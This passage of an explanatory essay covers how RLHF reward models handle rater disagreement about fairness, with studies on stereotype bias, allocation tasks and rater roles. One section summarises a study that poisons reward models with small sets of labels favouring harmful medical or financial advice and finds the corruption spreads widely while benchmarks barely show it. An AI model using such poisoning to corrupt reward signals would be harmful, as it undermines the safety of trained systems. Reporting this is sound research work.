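The proof that Xiao and colleagues offer to explain why RLHF works in practice is a partial explanation at best, because it treats each prompt separately, while a reward model learns from thousands of prompts at once. If many of those prompts involve similar choices between plans, a model that gives similar answers similar scores will probably learn the 60–40 split again, and B can regain its lead.

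A more reliable method is to collect several labels for each pair and train only on the majority's choice. This ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win, which is called the Copeland rule. A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first. Xiao and colleagues prove that the method satisfies all three standards when every rater has a complete ranking and the developer has everyone's choices. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already take a majority vote before training. However, a 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous one, and the 40% who object to A have no effect on its score.

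These guarantees also require a reward model that can give any score to any response. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) considers linear reward functions, which score a response by adding up its features with fixed weights. With that restriction, Bradley–Terry training can fail to rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the first. Neural reward models are much more flexible, so this problem mainly concerns simple scoring formulas.

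A developer might not want a single winner. Xiao and colleagues propose a standard called group preference matching, under which the system's answers reflect the share of raters who hold each view. For the three plans, the system would recommend A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. Ordinary RLHF doesn't meet this standard. With equal starting probabilities and a penalty weight of 1, a system trained on the fitted scores would recommend A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, even though no rater ranks C first.

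### Reward models that predict a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. The chance of choosing $a$ over $b$ is then

$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

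where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread means that the response's score depends heavily on hidden context. It doesn't mean that the model has seen too little data, and it can remain wide however many labels the developer collects.

This model can fit the choices between the three plans almost exactly. A gets a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1. B and C get means very close to 0 with hardly any spread, and B's mean is slightly higher than C's. Unlike the single scores, these results show that raters agree about B and C but are divided over A. The developer still has to decide whether to go by the mean or the low end. A has the highest mean, but its score at the 1st percentile is about −2.1, so a cautious developer would choose B.

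Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is partly known. Raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the combined data don't tell the reward model which standard applied. To measure the effect of hidden context, the researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that the responses themselves account for:

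$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but their values differ so much that a developer should compare datasets using only one version.

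The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one. The last two rows of the table are for the second version of the method.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
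| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the ordinary one when the researchers used its mean score. The improvement came from using the low end of its score distribution, which penalises responses that score well by one standard and badly by the other. This is a sensible precaution against harmful answers, but in a dispute about fairness it would favour whichever plan provokes the least disagreement.

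A wide spread also doesn't show which standards produced it. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random errors as hidden context, so careless raters can widen a spread, as can principled disagreement. They recommend that developers examine responses with wide spreads before releasing a system.

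## What reward models and trained systems show when tested

Developers can test a reward model by giving it pairs of responses and comparing the scores. Researchers who test reward models for "fairness" usually mean group fairness, which is whether the model gives equal scores to comparable responses about or for different social groups. This is different from testing whether the model has learned raters' fairness judgments, such as that plan B (5 and 5) is better than plan A (10 and 2).

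A reward model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose 69% of raters choose plan B over plan A, whoever the two people are, so B should score 0.8 higher. A reward model that scores A 0.8 higher regardless of people's race, sex or religion treats groups equally but reverses the raters' preference about shares. Another model scores B 0.8 higher but subtracts 0.5 from any response that mentions a particular religion. It ranks the plans correctly when both responses mention the same people, but it fails a test of group fairness.

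### Equal treatment of groups

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 16 reward models and 11 policies trained with DPO or similar methods. Many of their pairs come from StereoSet, a dataset of short contexts, each with three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence. A model with no leaning would score the stereotype above its opposite about half the time.

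The table gives the results for Skywork-8B, one of five models they studied closely. The percentages are conversions of the log-odds in the paper.

| Stereotypes about | Pairs | Opposite of the stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| All four | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because the leanings cancel out. All five models favoured gender stereotypes and opposed religious ones, although only one of the five religion results was statistically clear because the test had so few pairs on that topic. Among the 16 reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly opposed either. Seven models favoured racial stereotypes and seven opposed them. Of the 13 models with a score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for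 reward models, the seven that opposed racial stereotypes ranked highest.

A model could avoid stereotypes by giving low scores to any text that resembles one, even when the text is relevant. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore also paired each stereotype with the irrelevant sentence. Four of the five models scored the stereotype higher in 87% to 95% of pairs. This is poor evidence of prejudice, because a reward model should prefer text that fits the context.

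The fifth model, InternLM2-7B, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56% of pairs and was the only one of the five that opposed stereotypes overall. Among the 16 reward models, those that opposed stereotypes more strongly also tended to have a weaker preference for relevant text (a rank correlation of 0.63). A developer who picked a reward model for its low stereotype score might therefore get one that rewards irrelevant answers. But in InternLM2-7B, much of the apparent trade-off came from the wording of the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, the model favoured the irrelevant sentence in only about 13% of pairs and slightly favoured stereotypes overall.

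Two tests for gender bias can give different results for the same model. In Winogender, another dataset, paired sentences differ only in a word such as "she" or "he". ArmoRM-8B scored the female version higher in 51% of pairs, which looks unbiased. But on StereoSet it scored the version with the gender stereotype higher in about two thirds of pairs, more than the other four models did. A model can score "he" and "she" about equally and still give higher scores to conventional descriptions of women.

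In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score each word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models tended to give low scores to words for minority groups. One gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score of roughly 128,000 possible answers, below almost every fragment of computer code. Irrelevance alone doesn't explain that score, because fragments of code aren't sensible answers either. The researchers suspect that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe responses that lost their comparisons. If so, the reward model has learned to penalise a word merely because it appears alongside abuse.

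These tests keep the prompt the same and change the response. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) object that people from different groups ask different questions and seldom mention which group they belong to. They treated eight academic disciplines as occupational groups and collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each. Each prompt requested an abstract for one of the titles, and eight reward models scored the real abstract as the response. If the abstracts were equally good, a fair model should give each discipline the same average score. In every model, the averages differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines.

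This is weak evidence of unfairness. The abstracts may not be equally good, and reward models don't learn to compare answers to different prompts, because training compares only answers to the same prompt. Any amount that the model adds to every answer to a prompt cancels out. A reward model could score every economics abstract 2 points above every physics abstract and still rank the answers to each question correctly. In the exact solution described earlier, those 2 points wouldn't change the policy either.

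Song and colleagues also conclude that better reward models are fairer. They measure unfairness as the largest difference between disciplines, expressed as a percentage of the average score. This was 12% for the top-ranked model and 263% for one ranked 19th. But the percentage depends on where a model's scores are centred. Two groups with average scores of 1 and 2 differ by 67% on this measure, while groups with averages of 11 and 12 differ by 9%, although the gap is the same. When the researchers compared differences between disciplines with the variation within each, the top-ranked model had the second-largest differences of the eight models.

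### Judgments about shares

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also tested moral judgment with pairs from the ETHICS dataset. In its justice section, the five models scored reasonable statements above unreasonable ones in 83.5% to 90.5% of pairs. In its utilitarian section, where the correct answer is the more pleasant of two situations, they were right only 42% to 56% of the time. On the standard version of those questions, accuracy rose to between 69% and 79% when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation. As the researchers describe them, neither section has models choose between ways of dividing benefits, so we can't tell from a high justice score whether a model would favour plan A or plan B.

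A literature search found no direct test of reward models on unequal allocations, though such a test would require few resources. Researchers could write two equally clear responses, one recommending A and the other B, and compare the difference in the reward model's scores with the share of raters who choose B. Adding plans C (4 and 4) and D (9 and 6) would help separate concern for the total from dislike of inequality. Swapping the names of the two people would test group fairness with the same material.

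The closest evidence comes from language models that divide goods themselves. Their answers can show whether the finished system divides goods as people do, but not what any particular reward model has learned, because the answers depend on everything in the models' training.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in a 2007 study. Each problem lists how much a few people value several items, and the task is to find the fairest allocation, which may leave items unassigned. The researchers ran every model 100 times on each problem.

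They illustrate the possible standards with a smaller case, in which the first person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Values | Total | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45 and 40 | 85 | No envy |
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35 and 35 | 70 | Equal values |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | 110 | Best for the worse-off person |
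| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 and 40 | 120 | Largest total |

An allocation is free of envy if nobody would rather have someone else's items. An equal allocation can still produce envy. In the second row, both people get 35, but the first person would rather have item 1, which they value at 45.

People were far more willing than the models to choose an allocation just because it gave everyone equal value. In one problem, the only perfectly equal allocation met none of the other standards. It was the most common human answer, at 32.6%, while GPT-4o gave it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. In another problem, three people could each receive one item, worth 45, 40 and 45 to them. There were also 5 units of money, and giving them to the second person would bring everyone to 45. About 55% of people found this solution, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and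 none from the other two models. Across all the problems, the models mostly chose efficient allocations, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, even when the resulting values were very unequal.

The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of four or five allocations, mostly the ones people had proposed most often. GPT-4o then chose the perfectly equal option more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude chose it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it, and Gemini usually picked the option with the largest total.

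GPT-4o and Claude, then, leaned toward efficiency at least partly because they failed to find the equal allocation. Hosseini and Khanna report that the models often gave items one by one to whoever valued them most, and made logical errors in their explanations. Lack of skill can't explain why Gemini kept choosing the largest total from a short menu. The menu task is closer to what a reward model does, since a reward model scores existing responses. But the comparison with people is uneven, because people had to propose their own allocations.

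All four models date from 2024. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up with newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model judged its own share instead of dividing goods between others, so the study isn't a replication. The model played one of four pirates who had split ten items of treasure, and answered the same questions in the same order as one of 150 human participants. Some questions were about whether its share was acceptable, and others offered a swap with another pirate.

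The models' answers matched those of their human counterparts between 55% and 67% of the time. Phi-4, a small model, matched most often, at 67%, while GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61% of the time. The newer models were also much stricter. When participants could see everyone's items, people found their share acceptable 86% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-5.6-Terra. The newer models were strict mostly about envy. The most advanced models nearly always accepted envy-free allocations but almost never accepted those that met only a weaker standard.

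A stricter standard for one's own share doesn't imply a preference for equality. When a swap would benefit both pirates, every model made it more than 80% of the time, while people made it less than half the time. Many people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. The models' readiness to make mutually beneficial swaps fits the leaning toward efficiency in the earlier study.

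People accepted their share 73% of the time when asked whether it was acceptable, but kept it only 31% of the time when offered a swap. GPT-5.6-Terra's rates hardly differed between the two questions, at 30% and 26%. Han and colleagues read the written reasoning of three other models and found that the standard they applied depended largely on the question. The models mostly considered their own gain when they could swap, but considered proportional shares or envy when judging whether a share was acceptable. A developer who wants a system to apply a certain standard of fairness therefore has to test it on the kind of decision it will make.

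Han and colleagues also trained two small models on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on some questions, mainly by giving the most common answer, and Gemma 3's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. The researchers attribute these results to the small amount of data and don't rule out that such training could work.

Other researchers estimate a model's dislike of inequality with formulas like the one Fehr and Schmidt proposed. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a Gemma model an $\alpha$ of about 0.454 for getting less than the other player and a $\beta$ of about 0.542 for getting more, whereas people usually have a larger $\alpha$ than $\beta$. These estimates need caution because the model reportedly accepted any positive offer in the ultimatum game. Someone with that $\alpha$ would reject an offer of 2 units out of 10, since accepting would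 be worth 2 − 6 × 0.454, or about −0.7, and rejecting is worth 0. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes estimating dislike of inequality and decision errors together, and does so separately for each of three games. This would help distinguish a model that doesn't mind unequal shares from one that often miscalculates.

### What reward models inherit

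A reward model that favours equal shares may have learned this from its raters, but the preference may also come from the pretrained language model it was built on, which already has tendencies of its own.

To separate the two influences, researchers can train several reward models, changing the starting model while keeping the labels the same, and then changing the labels while keeping the starting model the same. Suppose they get these invented results for plan B's score minus plan A's:

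| Starting model | Raters who favour equal shares | Raters who favour the larger total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Changing the raters shifts the result by 0.8, and changing the starting model shifts it by 0.4. A developer who trained only the first model on the second group's labels would see a small preference for B and might wrongly attribute it to the raters.

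In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) varied the starting model in this comparison. They first tested ten public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of the question about the greatest or worst thing ever, and compared the scores of words that psychologists have sorted by theme. When the question was about something good, the Llama models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma models did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The Llama models also ranked words about fairness and authority higher, while the Gemma models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity.

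Public reward models differ in both their training data and their starting models, so the researchers trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical settings and the same preference data. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models' rankings of achievement and relationship words was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and stopped narrowing before it closed. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took about 100,000 to bring the two models close together. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, remained different even after 100,000 comparisons.

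The labels were identical, so they can't explain the remaining gap between the two models. The starting versions had already learned to follow instructions, so they might have carried over preferences from earlier raters. But the researchers found the same difference in versions that had only been pretrained on text, which suggests that pretraining is the main source.

The narrowing gap is evidence that preference data matter too. It doesn't measure the influence of raters' moral standards, because neither dataset came from raters selected for their values. The controlled experiment also tracked words about achievement and relationships, not fairness. Even a high score for the word "fairness" wouldn't show that a reward model prefers equal shares, since supporters of A and supporters of B could each call their own plan fair.

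The starting model may also explain some of the stereotype results. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that, among the 24 models with RewardBench scores, higher-ranked models more often opposed racial and religious stereotypes. The relationship disappeared when they compared models only with others from the same family. This is weaker evidence of inheritance than the controlled experiment provided, because models in a family often also share preference data.

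### Narrow preferences with broad effects

Preference data can also change a reward model's judgments on subjects the data don't cover. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two strong public reward models, each on 1,000 pairs of responses about medicine or finance. Each pair had one response with sound advice and one with plausible but harmful advice, and the labels always favoured the harmful one. The prompts expressed no belief or plan that a response could agree with, so the models couldn't simply be learning to reward sycophancy.

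The researchers then tested the models on 799 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice. A different AI model had written these pairs, so a reward model couldn't succeed just by recognising the style of the training data. As a control, they trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the more polite one was marked as preferred. The table shows how often the Llama-based reward model scored the harmful response higher.

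| Test questions | Before training | Trained on politeness | Trained on harmful medical advice | Trained on harmful financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Financial | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Legal | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| All eight kinds of advice | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| General open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |

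The control suggests that most of the change came from the harmful content rather than from narrow training in general, but the politeness training also had some effect. Puri and Prakash noticed that the more polite responses were often less specific, and that the harmful responses in the test were often more reassuring. A reward model that had learned to favour vague reassurance would sometimes pick harmful advice, even though it had not been trained to favour harm.

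The scores themselves show how a small dataset could have such a large effect. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, or vector, $h$, and calculates the score from the angle $\alpha$ between that vector and a nearly fixed direction $w$:

$$r = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert \cos\alpha$$

A smaller angle means a higher score. Before training, the average angle was 77.9° for sound responses and 92.8° for harmful ones. Politeness training reduced this 14.9° difference to about 1.2°, but sound responses still had the smaller angle. Training on harmful advice also narrowed the difference, then reversed it, so that the angle for harmful responses was smaller by 1.05° to 1.42°. Most of the narrowing happened in the first 10 of 63 training steps, when the model still favoured harmful advice in at most 8% of pairs. Once the difference was small, a slight further shift could reverse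 the ranking. The researchers haven't shown that the reversal requires the narrowing.

A developer could easily miss the change. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, the altered Llama-based models lost only about 5 points overall and still outscored the other original reward model. On its safety questions, they lost 6.6 and 11.0 points but did not start to favour unsafe answers in general, so they had learned something narrower than a preference for every kind of harm.

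Puri and Prakash argue that reward models are easier to corrupt than the language models they come from. When they used the same pairs to train the underlying Llama model with DPO, it favoured harmful responses in 67% to 71% of test pairs, up from 25%. For the underlying Qwen model, the rate rose only from 22.5% to about 30%, compared with over 90% for its reward model. However, they measured the language models' preferences by each response's probability, which isn't the same as a reward score.

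The experiment is strong evidence that narrow, consistent labels can reverse a reward model's judgments on related subjects. But the researchers reversed these labels on purpose, and ordinary raters are much less consistent. They also didn't train a policy on the altered reward models, so the effect on a chatbot remains unknown. Nor did they test whether views about how to divide things fairly spread in the same way. To test this, researchers could train a reward model on pairs of answers about salaries, always labeling the equal division as better, and then test it on inheritances or school places. For a control, they could train another model on salary pairs in which both answers propose the same division and differ only in clarity.

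## Whether fairness judgments should be kept, separated or removed

When raters judge fairness along with benefit, a developer can keep both in one label, collect them separately or try to remove fairness from the label. The argument for removal is that fairness is counted twice if the developer wants the label to record which option does more good, raters have already allowed for fairness in their choices, and a later stage of the system, such as a rule or a second training objective, also takes care of it.

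Suppose the developer thinks a plan's score should be the total of two people's shares minus 0.15 for each unit of gap between them. Plan A (10 and 2) then scores 12 − 0.15 × 8 = 10.8 and plan B (5 and 5) scores 10, so A is better. If raters already judge this way and the later stage subtracts the same penalty again, A falls to 9.6 and ranks below B, even though the developer and the raters all think A is better.

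Strong training would make the error much larger. Suppose each unit of score adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a choice, the starting model recommends both plans equally often, and the penalty weight $\tau$ is 0.1. The trained policy recommends A 98% of the time if fairness counts once, but 12% if it counts twice.

### Dworkin on external preferences

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related argument in a 1976 essay on law school admissions for The New York Review of Books. He wanted to explain why one law school could justly favour minority applicants while another could not justly exclude Black applicants, even if most people in the state preferred segregation. He argued that when officials work out which policy satisfies people best, they should count only personal preferences, meaning preferences about what one gets for oneself, and not external preferences.

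Dworkin imagines a town that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre, but not both. If 50 people want to use the theatre and 40 want to use the pool, all equally strongly, the theatre wins. But if another 20 people who would use neither favour the pool because they admire athletes, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin calls this a form of double counting, because each swimmer benefits from their own preference and from the preference of someone who likes to see them swim. He would exclude such preferences even when they are generous, because they make what people get depend on how much others respect them.

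One objection is that nobody in the town is counted twice. Each of the 110 people has one preference, and ignoring 20 of them denies those residents a say in how their town spends its money. Some of the 20 might also have a good reason, for example that poor children have nowhere else to swim. This objection defeats the charge of double counting, but Dworkin can still reply that people shouldn't lose medicine or a university place because their neighbours despise them. That reply is much stronger against prejudice than against a preference for equal shares, which doesn't require contempt for anyone.

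The double penalty on plan A is a different problem. The same gap lowers plan A's score twice, which is an error regardless of one's view of external preferences.

Dworkin's rule also can't be applied directly to most preference data. A rater who compares plans for two strangers receives no share under either plan, so all the rater's preferences about the shares are external, including a preference for the larger total. Removing them would leave nothing to learn from. Users who rate answers about their own lives do have personal preferences, but Dworkin concedes that personal and external preferences can be impossible to separate. For example, a white student's wish for white classmates is personal in form but often depends on contempt for other groups.

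Dworkin's essay supports handling fairness at a separate stage. He distinguishes arguments that a policy satisfies more preferences from "ideal" arguments that it makes a community more just. An ideal argument for equality doesn't depend on how many people want equality, so a developer could defend a fairness rule on its merits without counting the raters who like it.

### Where the argument for removal can fail

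Removing fairness from a measure of benefit makes sense only if fairness isn't part of the benefit. On a view associated with the philosopher John Broome, unfairness is itself a harm to the person who suffers it. On this view, if a manager gives the 10 in plan A to a friend, the person who gets 2 is worse off than if they had got the same 2 after a fair coin toss. A label that ignores this harm would overstate how much good the plan does. Fairness could still be counted twice if the developer also penalizes unfairness later, but the developer should then drop that penalty and keep the labels as they are.

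On this view, some fairness judgments still aren't judgments of benefit. Some raters prefer plan B to plan D (9 and 6) because B gives both people the same amount. D gives the second person one unit more than B does, so D would be worse for that person only if the unfairness itself harmed them by more than one unit. A rater who prefers B without believing this is judging how the units are divided, not how well anyone's life goes.

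The later stage may also not exist. None of the rating guidelines described earlier mentions a separate rule for dividing benefits. If a developer removes fairness from the labels and no later stage restores it, the system will favour the larger total. Whether this matters depends on how much weight the developer intended fairness to have. Plan B scores 10 throughout this table.

| How often fairness counts | Plan A's score, intended weight 0.15 | Plan A's score, intended weight 0.30 |
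|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 | 12 |
| Once | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| Twice | 9.6 | 7.2 |

Counting fairness twice wrongly makes B the winner when the intended weight is 0.15, and leaving it out wrongly makes A the winner when the intended weight is 0.30. A developer who doesn't know whether a later stage will deal with fairness therefore can't assume that removing fairness judgments is the cautious choice.

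The labels may already include part of the fairness penalty a developer wants. If 40% of raters subtract 0.15 for each unit of gap and the rest subtract nothing, the average penalty is 0.06 per unit. A developer who wants 0.15 could keep the labels and subtract another 0.09 per unit, which brings A back to 10.8. This simple average ignores distortions from pooling raters with different standards. The correction also requires an estimate of the penalty already in the labels, which can only be made with crossed pairs.

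Finally, the developer may want raters' moral views. In that case, removing them would defeat the purpose of asking.

### Three roles for raters

Whether a fairness judgment belongs in a label depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may give evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees.

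The table applies these roles to plans A and B. The last column supposes that 60% of raters choose A.

| Role | Possible question | Suitable raters | Treatment of the 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which plan fits the developer's policy? | People who judge as the designers would | Treat disagreement as error |
| Evidence about facts | Which plan will do more good? | People with relevant knowledge | Take the majority answer as more likely to be right |
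| Evidence about a community | Which plan would most people here call fairer? | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | Which plan should the system recommend? | A random or representative sample | Justify a decision rule, such as majority vote |

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project is Coyne's clearest example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under extension, raters should judge fairness only if the designers want them to, and by the designers' standards. The designers can overrule any label they consider wrong.

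Raters can provide evidence that the designers were mistaken. If 11 raters each have an independent 60% chance of being right about a fact, the majority is right about 75% of the time. This calculation doesn't work when one rater judges total benefit and another judges equality, because they are answering different questions. If the developer asks only which plan does more good, a preference for equal shares is a confound, unless unfairness is itself a harm.

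Removing raters' fairness judgments is hardest to justify if the raters have authority, because the developer is then overruling the people it asked to decide. Coyne thinks being paid to label data doesn't give raters that authority. They have it only if they represent the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Coyne argues that people who work for a developer can still hold authority over it, since governments create independent agencies and then leave them alone. The comparison is fair only if the developer also gives up the power to replace raters whose answers it dislikes.

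A project can easily give raters conflicting roles. AlpacaFarm told raters to follow their own preferences, but its researchers had selected the raters who agreed with them most. In Coyne's terms this is self-defeating, because selecting raters for agreement removes the independence they were asked to exercise. NVIDIA drops pairs on which raters disagree sharply, which suits a question with a correct answer but would be a poor way to learn how a divided public thinks benefits should be shared.

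Developers can also misdescribe the raters' role. If a company screens raters for agreement with its staff and then attributes the model's views on fairness to representatives of the public, the company is still responsible for those views, even though it appears to have passed that responsibility to the raters.

Coyne chooses between roles according to the kind of standard a question has. The evidence role suits questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the right dose of a drug, and questions about what a community finds offensive. Either extension or authority can suit questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Many disputes about fair shares seem to be of this kind, though someone who believes there are moral facts about fairness would choose the evidence role instead. A developer therefore has to take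 some position on what fairness is in order to choose a role.

### Separate questions and separate scores

Coyne recommends a separate rating task for each quality, with the raters, wording and treatment of disagreement chosen to suit it. For plans A and B, one group could judge which does more good and another which is fairer. The developer would then know that A wins on one quality and B on the other, instead of having a single vote that could be based on either.

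Separate questions collect different information. PKU-SafeRLHF has labels for which response is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) used each set of labels to rank 21 principles by how often they prevailed in a conflict. The overall ranking reversed the order of 25.6% of the pairs of principles relative to the helpfulness ranking, and 32.1% relative to the safety ranking. An overall label therefore can't replace a helpfulness or safety label.

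Collecting separate fairness judgments requires more labels and more computing power. The halo effect in Prolific's data also suggests that one rater's answers to different questions may not be independent. Using different raters for each question would reduce this problem but cost more. The developer still has to define "fairer", since one rater may think of equal shares and another of who did the work.

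With separate answers, the developer can train two reward models and combine them in a formula that outsiders can inspect:

$$r = r_{\text{benefit}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{fairness}}$$

This makes the weight $\lambda$ visible and lets the developer change it without collecting new labels. It also prevents fairness from being counted twice if the benefit labels exclude it and no later rule adds it again.

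Choosing $\lambda$ is hard because Bradley–Terry scores measure how consistently raters prefer one response, not how much the difference matters. Suppose 73% of raters say A does more good and 95% say B is fairer. The score gaps are about 1 in A's favour and 2.94 in B's, so B wins whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.34. If $\lambda$ is 1, B wins easily, but mainly because raters agree more about which is fairer than about which does more good. To set $\lambda$ sensibly, the developer also has to ask how much benefit people would give up for a fairer division.

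Coyne acknowledges that separation doesn't settle how to resolve conflicts between values. Any single reward already weights those values, so separation only makes the weighting visible. The weights could come from the designers, from evidence about public opinion or from people with authority to decide. Of the available remedies, separate scores come closest to solving double counting, but someone still has to make the main moral decision about how much each value should count.

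### How much written principles decide

A developer might try to limit raters' freedom by writing down principles, such as doing as much good as possible and avoiding large gaps. Neither plan B nor plan C (4 and 4) has a gap, so the rater should prefer B because it does more good. Between A and B, the principles conflict. Unless the developer also specifies how much benefit a smaller gap is worth, the rater still has to decide.

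Buyl and colleagues call this freedom discretion and measured it in PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They used the 21 principles from a project that had asked the public for rules for a chatbot. For each principle, GPT-4o judged which response in a pair followed it better, or whether there was no clear difference. The researchers then sorted the pairs into three groups. In a consensus pair, at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other. In a conflict pair, principles favour different responses. In an indifferent pair, no principle favours either response.

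Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. The researchers estimated how raters resolved these conflicts with a formula like the Bradley–Terry model, in which principles compete instead of responses:

$$P(\text{rater sides with } c \text{ over } c') = \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

Here $w_c$ is the priority of principle $c$. In HH-RLHF, raters gave high priority to rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism, and low priority to helpfulness and free speech. That order is unsurprising in a dataset about avoiding harm. No principle won every conflict, so a fixed ranking would not have reproduced the raters' choices.

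Raters also went against a consensus of the principles in 28.9% of such pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A consensus may mean that one principle favored a response and the other 20 favored neither. The raters hadn't been given the 21 principles, and they may have had good reasons that weren't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. When the researchers tested GPT-4o as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that consensus came from its own earlier judgments.

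Written principles make some choices easier to criticise, but they still require judgment. Adding principles can reduce indifference but create new conflicts. More specific principles may conflict less often but cover fewer cases.

The trained system may also not resolve conflicts between principles the way the raters did. In HH-RLHF, two reward models the researchers trained ranked 14.3% and 20.5% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human raters. The language models then trained on those rewards reversed 71.2% and 43.9% of the pairs, no better than before training. The researchers measured this by asking the language models to choose between responses, so the models' own answers to users might have followed the raters' priorities more closely. A developer who wants a certain balance between benefit and fairness should test for it in the finished system.

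### Choosing without knowing one's own position

Whoever chooses the principles or the weight may favour whatever benefits them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in society they will have. Harsanyi similarly imagined people choosing with an equal chance of being anyone, but Rawls expected them to give priority to the worst off instead of choosing the highest average.

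Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested this with 2,508 people in five studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of unequal quality, with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were computer programs, though participants in all but one study believed they were human. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had, and the others chose before finding out.

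The table gives the odds that people behind the veil chose to help the worst off, relative to the odds among people who knew their position.

| Study | People recruited | Difference from the basic design | Odds ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | None | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played a real-time game | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
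| 5 | 235 | Principles had only the names "A" and "B" | Not significant (p = 0.21) |

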